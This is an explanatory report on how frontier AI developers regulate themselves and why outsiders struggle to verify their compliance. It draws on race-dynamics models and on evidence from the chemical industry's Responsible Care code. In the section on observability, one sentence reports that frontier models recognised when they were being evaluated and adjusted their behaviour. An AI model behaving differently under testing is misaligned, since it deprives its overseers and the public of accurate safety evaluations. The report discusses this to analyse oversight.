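# Self-regulation by AI developers and their advisory committees when compliance is hard to observe

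## What is self-regulation in AI, and what can outsiders see of it?

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry sets, monitors and enforces rules for itself. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly applies to frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They test their models for dangerous capabilities (such as breaking into computer networks or giving useful help with a biological weapon), write policies on extreme risks and sign pledges to governments. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, class all of this as self-regulation, along with companies' joint work on safety practices through bodies like the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

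Most of these arrangements are only a few years old. In July 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required the companies to make, and more followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

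### Where self-regulation stops and law begins

*Initial assessments of when to adopt self- or co-regulation* (2016), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, sorts the options by how much the state is involved. Under self-regulation, an industry administers its own solution without formal oversight. Under co-regulation, some form of statutory control backs the industry's rules. Full statutory intervention involves the state most. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* also includes quasi-regulation, which falls between self-regulation and co-regulation. In Australian usage, the term covers rules that a government encourages companies to follow but has not enacted.

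American stockbroking is a standard example of co-regulation. Brokerage firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates them under the supervision of a government agency.

AI arrangements fit this scale less neatly. The White House pledges are probably quasi-regulation, since a government negotiated them and no statute backs them. The European Union's AI Act is closer to co-regulation, because it imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models and a 2025 Code of Practice guides companies in meeting them. Under California's SB 53, developers still write their own safety frameworks, but the law's transparency requirements limit how much they can keep private.

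According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, where no statute applies, enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Such a scheme can bind at most its members, so it cannot reach a company that declines to join or someone who downloads and modifies a model with openly available parameters.

### The layers in and around a company

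Several bodies and documents can limit what a developer does, and they differ a good deal in how much power they have.

| Layer | Who writes or appoints it | Whom it answers to | Can it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pledge | The companies, often with a government | The public and the other signatories | No |
| Safety framework | The company's management | Management and the board | Only while the company keeps it in force |
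| Advisory body | Management or the board | Whoever appointed it | No, unless the company grants it a veto |
| Board committee | The board, from among its directors | The full board | Yes, within its delegated powers |
| Internal safety team | Management | Executives | Only with the executives' backing |
| Hired auditor | The company, by contract | The company, on the contract's terms | No, it can only report |

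Real companies mix these. In Bengio and colleagues' summary of the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework, a business unit leader approves the risk assessment for models with the second-highest risk score. For models with the highest score, "an independent committee" must approve it, such as NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee. A body that might only advise elsewhere therefore has something like a veto, though under a policy that NVIDIA can rewrite.

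An outsider could not fill in the table with much confidence for many companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that developers publish a governance map and a register of decisions. This would appeal to companies because the documents would reveal information about governance to rivals but very little about capabilities.

### Why compliance is hard to observe

Compliance means doing what a rule or promise requires, whether or not anyone can see it. Verification means establishing compliance with evidence that does not depend on the company's word. Verification faces four obstacles, which should be considered separately because removing one can leave the others in place. For example, a company could open every test log to inspectors without having made a promise specific enough to check the logs against.

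Outsiders do not see training runs, the internal use of unreleased models or most test results. They cannot tell how well a company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model), or how much staff time and computing power go to safety. The products on sale are a poor guide because, as Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Much of this secrecy has legitimate reasons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that details of a safeguard can help people break it, and that companies already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats for that reason. Secrecy alone is therefore weak evidence of a breach, and publishing everything is not a realistic solution.

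Some promises are too vague to test, even for someone with full access. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. An inspector can find a breach of the rule, but could argue indefinitely with the company about what "safe" means. Vagueness is not necessarily evasive, because detailed rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues think broad principles may serve better while nobody is sure which safety practices work. Outsiders also cannot hold a company to rules they have not read. In August 2026, a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others led to a new voluntary framework, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government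 kept the rulebook private.

The harm may also be rare or late. A careless restaurant kitchen makes customers ill within days, so customers can learn something from a clean record. Suppose a careful AI developer runs a 0.1% risk of a disaster each year and a careless one runs a 1% risk. After five years, the careful developer has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 95.1% chance. An observer who initially gave a developer a 50% chance of being careful should raise that to only about 51% after five years without a disaster. These figures are invented, but an observer learns very little from a clean record whenever the total risk over the period is small for both kinds of developer. Lesser harms happen more often, but Bengio and colleagues describe many of them as diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, with responsibility spread over the model's developer, the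 makers of applications, the businesses that deploy them and the users.

Finally, few people outside the companies can check their claims. A state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent researchers cannot build their own copy to test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has specialists, but developers decide whether to give it access and can withdraw it, as Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Even with access, testers may not learn what a model can do. Rost cites work in which frontier models recognised that they were under evaluation with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. He adds that tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The company may therefore know little more than outsiders about what its model cannot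 do, and it can be wrong even when it tests in good faith, exactly as promised.

### One promise, fact by fact

Developers promise, in various wordings, to test for dangerous capabilities before release. To confirm that a developer kept this promise for a single model, an outsider would need at least the facts below. The right-hand column describes usual practice, though companies differ.

| Fact | Who can see it |
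|---|---|
| When the company released the model to customers | Public |
| Which capabilities the company counts as dangerous, and at what level | Disclosed at the company's choice |
| Which tests it ran, and the scores | Disclosed at the company's choice |
| When the tests took place | Disclosed at the company's choice |
| Whether an outside group also tested the model, and on what terms | Disclosed at the company's choice |
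| Whether the version tested was the version released | Normally hidden |
| How hard the testers tried to bring the capability out | Normally hidden |
| Whether the model had met the test questions in training | Normally hidden |
| Whether the company left out or softened any results | Normally hidden |
| Whether staff were using the model internally before the tests | Normally hidden |
| Who judged the results good enough, and who disagreed | Normally hidden |

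The release itself is always public, but the company chooses what else to disclose. Transparency laws in California and the EU have begun to limit that choice, mostly for safety frameworks and risk reporting.

Companies tend to make their disclosures in a system card, a report published with a new model. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company withheld bad findings. Outside groups that test a model with privileged access usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Sometimes the public does not learn who the testers were. Even an auditor with generous access faces what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. The auditor can check every document the company hands over and still not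 know whether the company failed to mention another training run or test.

Outsiders have a few ways to detect a possible breach. A release with no test report is suspicious, although the company may have tested without publishing the results. Outside researchers can also test the released model and find a dangerous capability that the company's report missed. That would be embarrassing, but it would not show a breach, because the company promised only to test. Read literally, the promise allows the company to test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. If "release" means release to customers, the promise also doesn't cover earlier use by the company's own staff.

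### Conflict of interest, bias and independence

Because so much of the evidence is inside the company, outsiders have to rely on people who can see it, and it matters what those people stand to gain. A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes impartial judgement also has a stake in the outcome. Bias is a systematic lean in judgement, which the person may not notice. A conflict can cause bias but does not prove it. A safety manager who owns company shares and has to advise on whether to delay a launch has a conflict, but may still give the right advice.

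Bias can arise without such a stake. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which close-knit teams suppress doubts and explain warnings away. They regard the developers' own conflict of interest as structural. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also competes on speed and market position, which can pressure safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

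Independence is the usual remedy, but an overseer can be independent in some respects and not others. Financial independence means that the overseer's income and wealth do not depend on the company. This is hard to arrange, since even an auditor with money in an index fund may own a small share of the company under audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Informational independence means that the overseer can get the facts without relying on what the company chooses to show. Security from dismissal means that the company cannot remove the overseer over an unwelcome finding. Ofcom's criteria for self-regulatory bodies touch on this last point by calling for an independent appeals mechanism and, in the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, suggesting arbitrators from outside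 the industry on fixed contracts.

In practice, bodies with one of these forms of independence tend to lack another. An internal safety team sees a great deal, but its members depend on the company for their jobs. The AI Security Institute gets its mandate from the British government, and no developer can dismiss its staff, but before release it sees only the models that developers agree to show it.

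### The case for self-regulation and the case against

The general case for self-regulation rests on speed, cost and knowledge. The ALRC's *Factors in determining regulatory form* lists greater flexibility, potentially lower costs, the use of industry expertise and quick handling of complaints. Speed matters more than usual in AI, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation takes years. Schuett and colleagues accept much of the argument from knowledge, assuming that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Rost rates voluntary commitments as failing four of six criteria of legitimate governance, though he notes that these are one analyst's ratings. But he grants that the leading developers have invested more in safety than any law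 required.

Against this, Schuett and colleagues argue that market incentives will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety, because other people bear part of the cost of an accident and the cost could exceed what the company can pay in compensation. They also think democratic governments should have a say in a technology with such large effects, even if every developer behaved well. Rost objects that voluntary commitments meet none of his three conditions for accountability: others can observe the conduct, the company has to justify it to a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. Ofcom, writing about industries in general, concludes that statute may be the only option where companies have little incentive to fix a problem, and that in other cases a regulatory backstop can give them enough reason to follow their own rules.

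Developers know more about their models than anyone else does. Defenders of self-regulation take this as a reason to let developers write the rules, while critics take it as a reason not to rely on their word. Schuett and colleagues try to address both points. They propose that the law require developers to follow broad principles and let them work out how, while regulators and third parties closely monitor their compliance. This plan requires overseers who can see what the company is doing. Where they cannot, and no law compels the company, its restraint depends on whether it has its own reasons to keep its word.

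## When does a company gain by keeping a promise that is hard to check?

A company that cares only about profit keeps a promise if breaking it would cost more than it brings in. Let g be the gain from a breach, such as the extra revenue from releasing a model a month early. Let q be the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the breach in time for a penalty to matter. Let L be the loss that follows discovery, whether it comes from fines, lawsuits, departing customers or departing staff. The company complies if

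q × L ≥ g

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping the safety tests it promised, and would lose $400 million if anyone found out. (The dollar figures here are illustrative.) It complies if the chance of detection is at least 12.5%. If outsiders would notice only one such breach in twenty, the expected loss is $20 million, so the developer still gains by skipping the tests. At that detection rate, deterring the breach would require a loss of $1 billion. At one in a hundred, it would require $5 billion, which may be more than the company has to lose, so harsh penalties can make up for poor detection only to a point.

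Late discovery reduces the expected loss from breaking a promise and can increase the gain. With a 20% chance of detection, a $400 million loss has an expected value of $80 million. If discovery takes two years and the company discounts future money at 20% a year, the $400 million is worth about $278 million today. The expected loss then falls to $56 million, barely above the $50 million gain. If the company also earns that $50 million in each of the two years before discovery, breaking the promise pays.

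An honest company may also be penalized for a breach it did not commit, and vague promises make such errors more likely. If f is the chance of a false accusation, the condition becomes (q − f) × L ≥ g. With q at 20% and f at 10%, keeping the promise reduces the developer's expected penalty by only $40 million, which is less than it gains by skipping the tests, so it skips them. A penalty of $600 million would deter it, but an honest company would then face an expected loss of $60 million for having made the promise, and where promises are voluntary it could decline to make one. If accusers are as likely to blame an honest company as a dishonest one, no penalty will deter a breach.

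### A race in which companies can make pledges

So far we have treated g, the gain from cutting corners, as a fixed number, but it depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of this. In it, AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of finishing first weakens their reasons for care. Each developer chooses only once. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that the model therefore leaves out the question of what developers can observe about each other.

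*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race that runs over many rounds and in which companies can make pledges. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which costs c and moves at speed 1, and unsafe development, which costs nothing and moves at a higher speed s. They split a market benefit of b per round in proportion to their speeds. The table gives the row company's payoff, with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

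| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

With the same numbers, a company earns more in a single round by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) notes. Two unsafe companies also earn more than two safe ones, because they split the same market without paying for precautions. Any case for safety in this model therefore has to rest on the risk of disaster.

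The first company to complete W steps wins a prize B, and companies that tie share it. At the end of the race, a company that was unsafe throughout has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it earned. In the main calculations W is 100 and B is 10,000, so the prize is worth 100 per step. The market income in the table hardly matters by comparison, and leaving it out gives two simple thresholds.

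The lower threshold comes from comparing two safe companies with two unsafe ones. The companies in each pair share the prize, but the unsafe pair reaches it s times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − p. The pair does better by being safe if 1 > s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/s, or 0.33.

The upper threshold concerns what companies end up doing. Han and colleagues assume that companies tend to copy whoever earns more. In a large population, safety then tends to spread if a safe company earns more than an unsafe one against a rival equally likely to be either. A safe company gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and the unsafe company gets it s times as fast. Safety therefore spreads only if 1 > 3s(1 − p), which means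 p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78.

| Disaster risk for a company that is always unsafe | Better for the companies as a group | What companies end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 0.78 | Safe development | Safe development |

Regulation or pledges would have to solve the dilemma in the middle row, which grows with the number of competitors. In an earlier version of the model, in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the upper threshold rises to 0.94 with five teams because a single reckless team is enough to win the race.

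"Better" here refers only to the companies' own payoffs, so the thresholds are not advice on how much risk society should accept. A 30% chance of disaster looks acceptable in the model because the only harm from a disaster is that the reckless company loses its winnings. If disasters also harmed the public, the lower threshold would be lower, perhaps by a lot.

Han and colleagues then let companies pledge to be safe before the race starts. A pledge takes effect only if both companies make it. There are five strategies:

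- Pledge, be safe if the rival pledges too, and never punish anyone.
- Pledge, be safe if the rival pledges too, and punish a rival who breaks the pledge.
- Make no pledge and be safe anyway.
- Make no pledge and be openly unsafe.
- Pledge and be unsafe anyway.

Punishment slows the cheat down, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main example. It also slows the punisher, by 0.3 in the favourable case, which still leaves the punisher ahead of the cheat.

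With these strategies available, companies mostly do what is best for them as a group. Openly unsafe companies prevail when the risk is low, punishers prevail in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and at higher risks companies are safe without a pledge. Punishing all unsafe companies, whether or not they signed a pledge, does worse. If punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, it suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the companies. If it harms the punisher a lot, much unsafe development remains in the dilemma zone. Pledges help because a company that refuses to sign reveals its intentions, and the signatories then race against it instead of letting it win. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing.

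In AI, the cheats to worry about are those that pledge safety but develop unsafely, because outsiders can't tell them from honest signatories. They do badly in the model because their rivals always notice, though some survive when punishing them slows the punisher by a full unit of speed, which brings it to a standstill. If rivals could not see the breach, nobody would punish it. The cheat would then race at full speed against a company that had committed to going slowly, and no position in the model has a higher payoff.

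### When rivals may not notice

The 2019 version of the model includes a chance that others discover unsafe development in any given round, in which case the company loses its market income for that round. In a short race, better detection barely shrinks the dilemma zone. With the numbers above, going from no detection to certain detection lowers the upper threshold from 0.775 to 0.76. Taking away the company's market income in every later round as well doesn't help either.

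The inequality explains this. Detection is certain, but L is tiny, since the company loses at most 2.4 in a round while competing for a prize worth 100 a round. The punishment in the 2021 model works much better because it slows the cheating company and so makes it less likely to win the prize. For AI, this suggests that a small fine or a week of bad press will do little to deter a company that expects to win the market, however good the inspectors are, but a sanction that delayed its next model might do a lot.

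Detection matters much more in a long race, where the prize is distant and current income matters most. With a million steps and the same b, c and s, the formulas in Han and colleagues' 2019 paper imply that safe development does better than unsafe development if the disaster risk is above 0.64 with no detection, or above 0.34 with a 30% chance of detection per round. With a 50% chance of detection, safe development does better at any level of risk. Real developers sell current products and also compete for a lasting lead, so they probably fall between the two cases.

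In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play an AI race game with a maximum disaster risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. They found no significant difference in safe choices between 60% and 90%, though they had expected more safe choices at higher risk. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so, or when they had fallen behind. The participants weren't running companies, and they could see every move their opponent made, so the experiment didn't test whether merely suspecting a hidden breach has the same effect. Rost describes a similar pattern among AI developers, where one company's weaker standards give the others a market incentive to follow.

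### Why a lag in seeing rivals' progress matters

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that respond to each other and can change how fast they build capability at any moment. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations. It rises at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

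In "racing", both companies always go at top speed. In "pacing", companies that are level at the safety threshold advance only as fast as the threshold rises, and a company in the lead may wait for the other to catch up. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither company could gain by departing from it. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only lasting pacing is when the danger is high. Both are equilibria at levels of danger in between.

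As an illustration, suppose that safety rises at half the companies' top speed, and that the disaster risk is constant whenever capability is above the threshold. Suppose also that, at top speed, a company's own progress adds 20% a year to its profit and its rival's progress takes away 10%. Above the first boundary, a disaster risk of 5% a year, the companies do better by pacing together than by racing together. Above the second, 10% a year, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. Between the two boundaries, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so both might race even though both would rather pace. A promise could help here if the other company believed it.

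Companies have internal models that their rivals can't see, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before a new capability becomes public and starts to earn money. During the lag, a company that breaks an understanding to pace can go at top speed unobserved. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the company has a lead that it keeps. The lag therefore raises g, and a longer lag gives a larger lead.

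With the same inputs and a discount rate of 30% a year, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about two years if the disaster risk is 7% a year, but only up to about five months if the risk is 5.5%. It can be sustained with any lag if the risk is above 10%, and fails with even the shortest lag if the risk is below 5%. Racing remains an equilibrium in all these cases. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator working inside the company, such as the nonprofit METR.

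This analysis is optimistic in assuming that the rival always finds out in the end. Outsiders may never learn that a company has broken a promise about testing or security. *Racing to Ruin* is more pessimistic about poor monitoring. There, when the danger is high, each company would like to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

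A lag that is tolerable at first may also become too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarts can catch up. In the illustrative calibration, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's position if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but under 6 months if it restarted two years later. Cooperation can last until about month 19, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. The model is about governments, but companies' computing power grows too, so an inspection schedule that is fast enough today could be too slow in two years.

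### One company's restraint and a common rule

Gan also models a race between three companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. If any of them causes a catastrophe, all three lose their commercial stakes.

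The companies go faster than is good for them as a group because each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and each is more likely to win a commercial prize if it arrives early. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. As a result, a racing company will accept another month of delay only if the delay cuts the danger by 33 times as much as a common rule would require.

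| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company holds back and the others respond | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

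The 75% racing risk is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If the racing risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The 50% research share for racing companies is also an assumption, and Gan sets the strength of the competition for the prize to match it. The comparison between rows is more informative than any single number. One company that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The 6% figure requires almost no capability research for years, and it is hard to imagine companies or governments accepting that. The version with a 12-month limit seems closer to what might be politically possible, but it leaves the risk at 47%.

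In this model, companies would not keep an unenforced pledge to follow the common rule, because at the slow pace each would gain by speeding up. Secrecy makes this worse, since a company that speeds up unnoticed improves its odds against rivals who are still keeping the pledge. If every company instead published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the common-rule pace on their own. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall well short of this because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the releases too.

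Gan applies the model to the Accord, whose terms include safety controls and audits but no penalties or limit on speed. Gan predicts that the audits can lower the risk without slowing the race. For example, if audits led every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the companies would also raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%, which would undo part of the benefit. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would lower the risk to about 4%.

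This prediction follows fairly directly from how the model represents audits. In the model, audits can change how much safety work companies do or how productive that work is, but they never delay a release. The model therefore doesn't cover an auditor whose bad report affects speed by delaying an AI system's release. Gan also says the model can't predict how well the Accord's monitoring will work.

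The paper states other limits. In its model, companies choose one research share and stick to it, so they can't react to a rival's visible lead. Customer revenue doesn't affect their choices, and computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever they do. The inputs are illustrative, not estimated from data. The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12% or the race is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of competition then makes companies choose the assumed pace.

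### Reasons to comply without an inspector

These models omit or cover only briefly several reasons a company might keep a promise when no inspector is watching. Only some of these reasons depend on someone seeing a breach.

A company that expects its own recklessness to ruin it has a reason to keep a safety promise even if nobody can check. This is why companies choose safety in the highest-risk zone of Han and colleagues' model, and why pacing continues despite any lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is high enough. But the company has to believe that the danger is that large, and even then it considers only part of the harm.

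Even well-meaning developers can cause harm by mistake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to the unilateralist's curse, which means that the more developers there are, each judging alone with imperfect knowledge, the more likely it is that at least one makes a harmful mistake. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them does so.

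Staff who care about safety can deter a breach that outsiders would miss, but only if the staff can see it themselves. They are close enough to notice, and the company suffers if they resign or go public, so they can raise both q and L. Many seem to care about safety. Fudenberg and Koh cite a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI. But signing a public statement is much easier than exposing one's employer, and a company can restrict who knows about a sensitive project.

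A company can be held liable only if someone notices the harm and traces it back to the company. This can happen years later, and a court can order the company to hand over documents that outsiders could not have seen before. Liability is therefore useful against ordinary accidents, but less useful against a catastrophe, because the company may no longer exist to be sued.

Reputation depends almost entirely on what others see, so a company can keep its good name by hiding a breach and gets no credit for complying in secret. A good reputation may even reduce scrutiny. Innes and Sam (2008) list fewer inspections among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, along with avoiding boycotts and future liability. If regulators do reward volunteers in this way, they become less likely to detect breaches by the companies that have made promises.

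The remaining reason to keep such a promise is to head off regulation. An appliance industry official once advised companies to "move faster than the government". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned this idea into a formal theory, using pollution as the example. In their theory, companies first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law. Any resulting law takes effect, and the companies then compete in the market.

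Companies can prevent the lobbying by doing enough voluntarily that a law is no longer worth the effort. In a simplified example, a law would be worth 100 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 30. If companies voluntarily do something worth 75, a law would add only 25, so consumers don't campaign. This works only for a middle range of campaign costs. If organising is very expensive, companies face no threat and do nothing. If it is very cheap, companies would have to do so much to satisfy consumers that they may not try. The range is wider when companies can coordinate their voluntary measures.

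The theory has some empirical support. In their 1998 working paper, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett looked at 17 toxic chemicals whose release US law did not restrict. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where a larger share of the population belonged to conservation groups, which the economists used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

This evidence comes from a setting where outsiders could see companies' toxic releases, because the federal government had required companies to disclose them since 1987. The theory also assumes that consumers observe the voluntary measures and that companies can't reverse them. Under those assumptions, and some others about lobbying, both companies and consumers end up better off than if they had fought over a law. AI pledges don't meet either assumption very well, because outsiders can't observe much of the promised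 conduct and, as Rost notes, companies revise their commitments unilaterally. A developer could therefore make a pledge, wait for the pressure for a law to fade, and then quietly do less.

The pledge might not need to be very demanding to head off regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on environmental rules in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was largest when every company in the industry joined. People respond to the programme as they understand it, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to announce something credible. That goal gives it a reason to comply only to the extent that people would find out about a breach while they could still respond with a law.

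Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, observes that voluntary agreements between governments and companies are fairly common even where there is no strong threat of regulation. Some may be weak substitutes that governments turn to when political opposition rules out environmental taxes. A voluntary agreement is therefore poor evidence that the companies feared a law, or that they have much reason to keep the agreement.

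## Has industry self-regulation worked elsewhere, and could AI copy it?

Other industries have regulated themselves for decades, and economists have measured the results in a few of them. The American chemical industry is the best test. Its companies made a detailed joint promise in 1989, when federal law already required them to disclose their toxic releases, so outsiders could check the promise against the data.

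### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in the industry's polls, most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. According to Jennifer Nash, who compared codes of this kind across American industries, such codes appear only where people think an industry is unsafe, lacks self-control or cannot be trusted.

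The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Its section on pollution called for ongoing reductions without giving an amount, so a company might have complied by using less office paper (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

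King and Lenox collected release reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's releases from its number of employees and its line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction. This way, a plant would not look careless merely because it was large or in an unavoidably dirty business.

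Members of Responsible Care improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly 50% over the period, but the cuts sped up after 1990 because of companies outside the programme, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies that had not joined.

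There is stronger evidence that the programme failed to improve its members than that it made them worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, since membership rose from 130 to 160 in six years. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

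Companies also choose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect harder to measure. The programme will look less effective than it is if companies that find pollution hard to cut join to learn from others, and more effective than it is if companies that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from the companies' reasons for joining, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

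Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method relies on the fact that a company joins Responsible Care with all its plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to end up in the programme for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers used such differences to compare otherwise similar plants inside and outside the programme, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about three and a half years of that decline.

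The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a slightly smaller sample and found no effect on average, though several versions of its analysis showed increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size. The method also assumes that events at one plant don't affect pollution at another. If Dow paid for the New Jersey clean-up by postponing work in Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the delay to Responsible Care. But neither the draft nor the later paper found that the programme led the average member to cut pollution.

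Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied the programme's effect on accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and their results favour the programme. One plausible explanation is that accidents hurt the company itself. An explosion destroys its plant, injures its workers and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an industry code may help companies do what already serves their interests, such as preventing an accident that would ruin them, without getting them to protect anyone else.

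### Joining for cover, and what certification changed

Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the participants who have most to hide. A company that performs poorly can gain a lot from joining an industry code that nobody enforces, because membership makes it look like everyone else. After an accident, it can also cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", and it works only while outsiders cannot judge companies individually.

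They found that members in 1990 polluted more than non-members of the same size and line of business, and also tended to operate in dirtier parts of the industry. But this doesn't prove that poor performers joined to protect their reputations. Responsible Care became a condition of belonging to a trade association founded in 1872, so most of these companies were already members when the code was introduced. Companies that joined over the next six years were not noticeably dirtier than existing members, and clean companies did not leave. The results fit moral hazard better, because members could benefit from the association's good name while making less effort themselves. As Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry, which gives each company less reason to prevent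 the failure.

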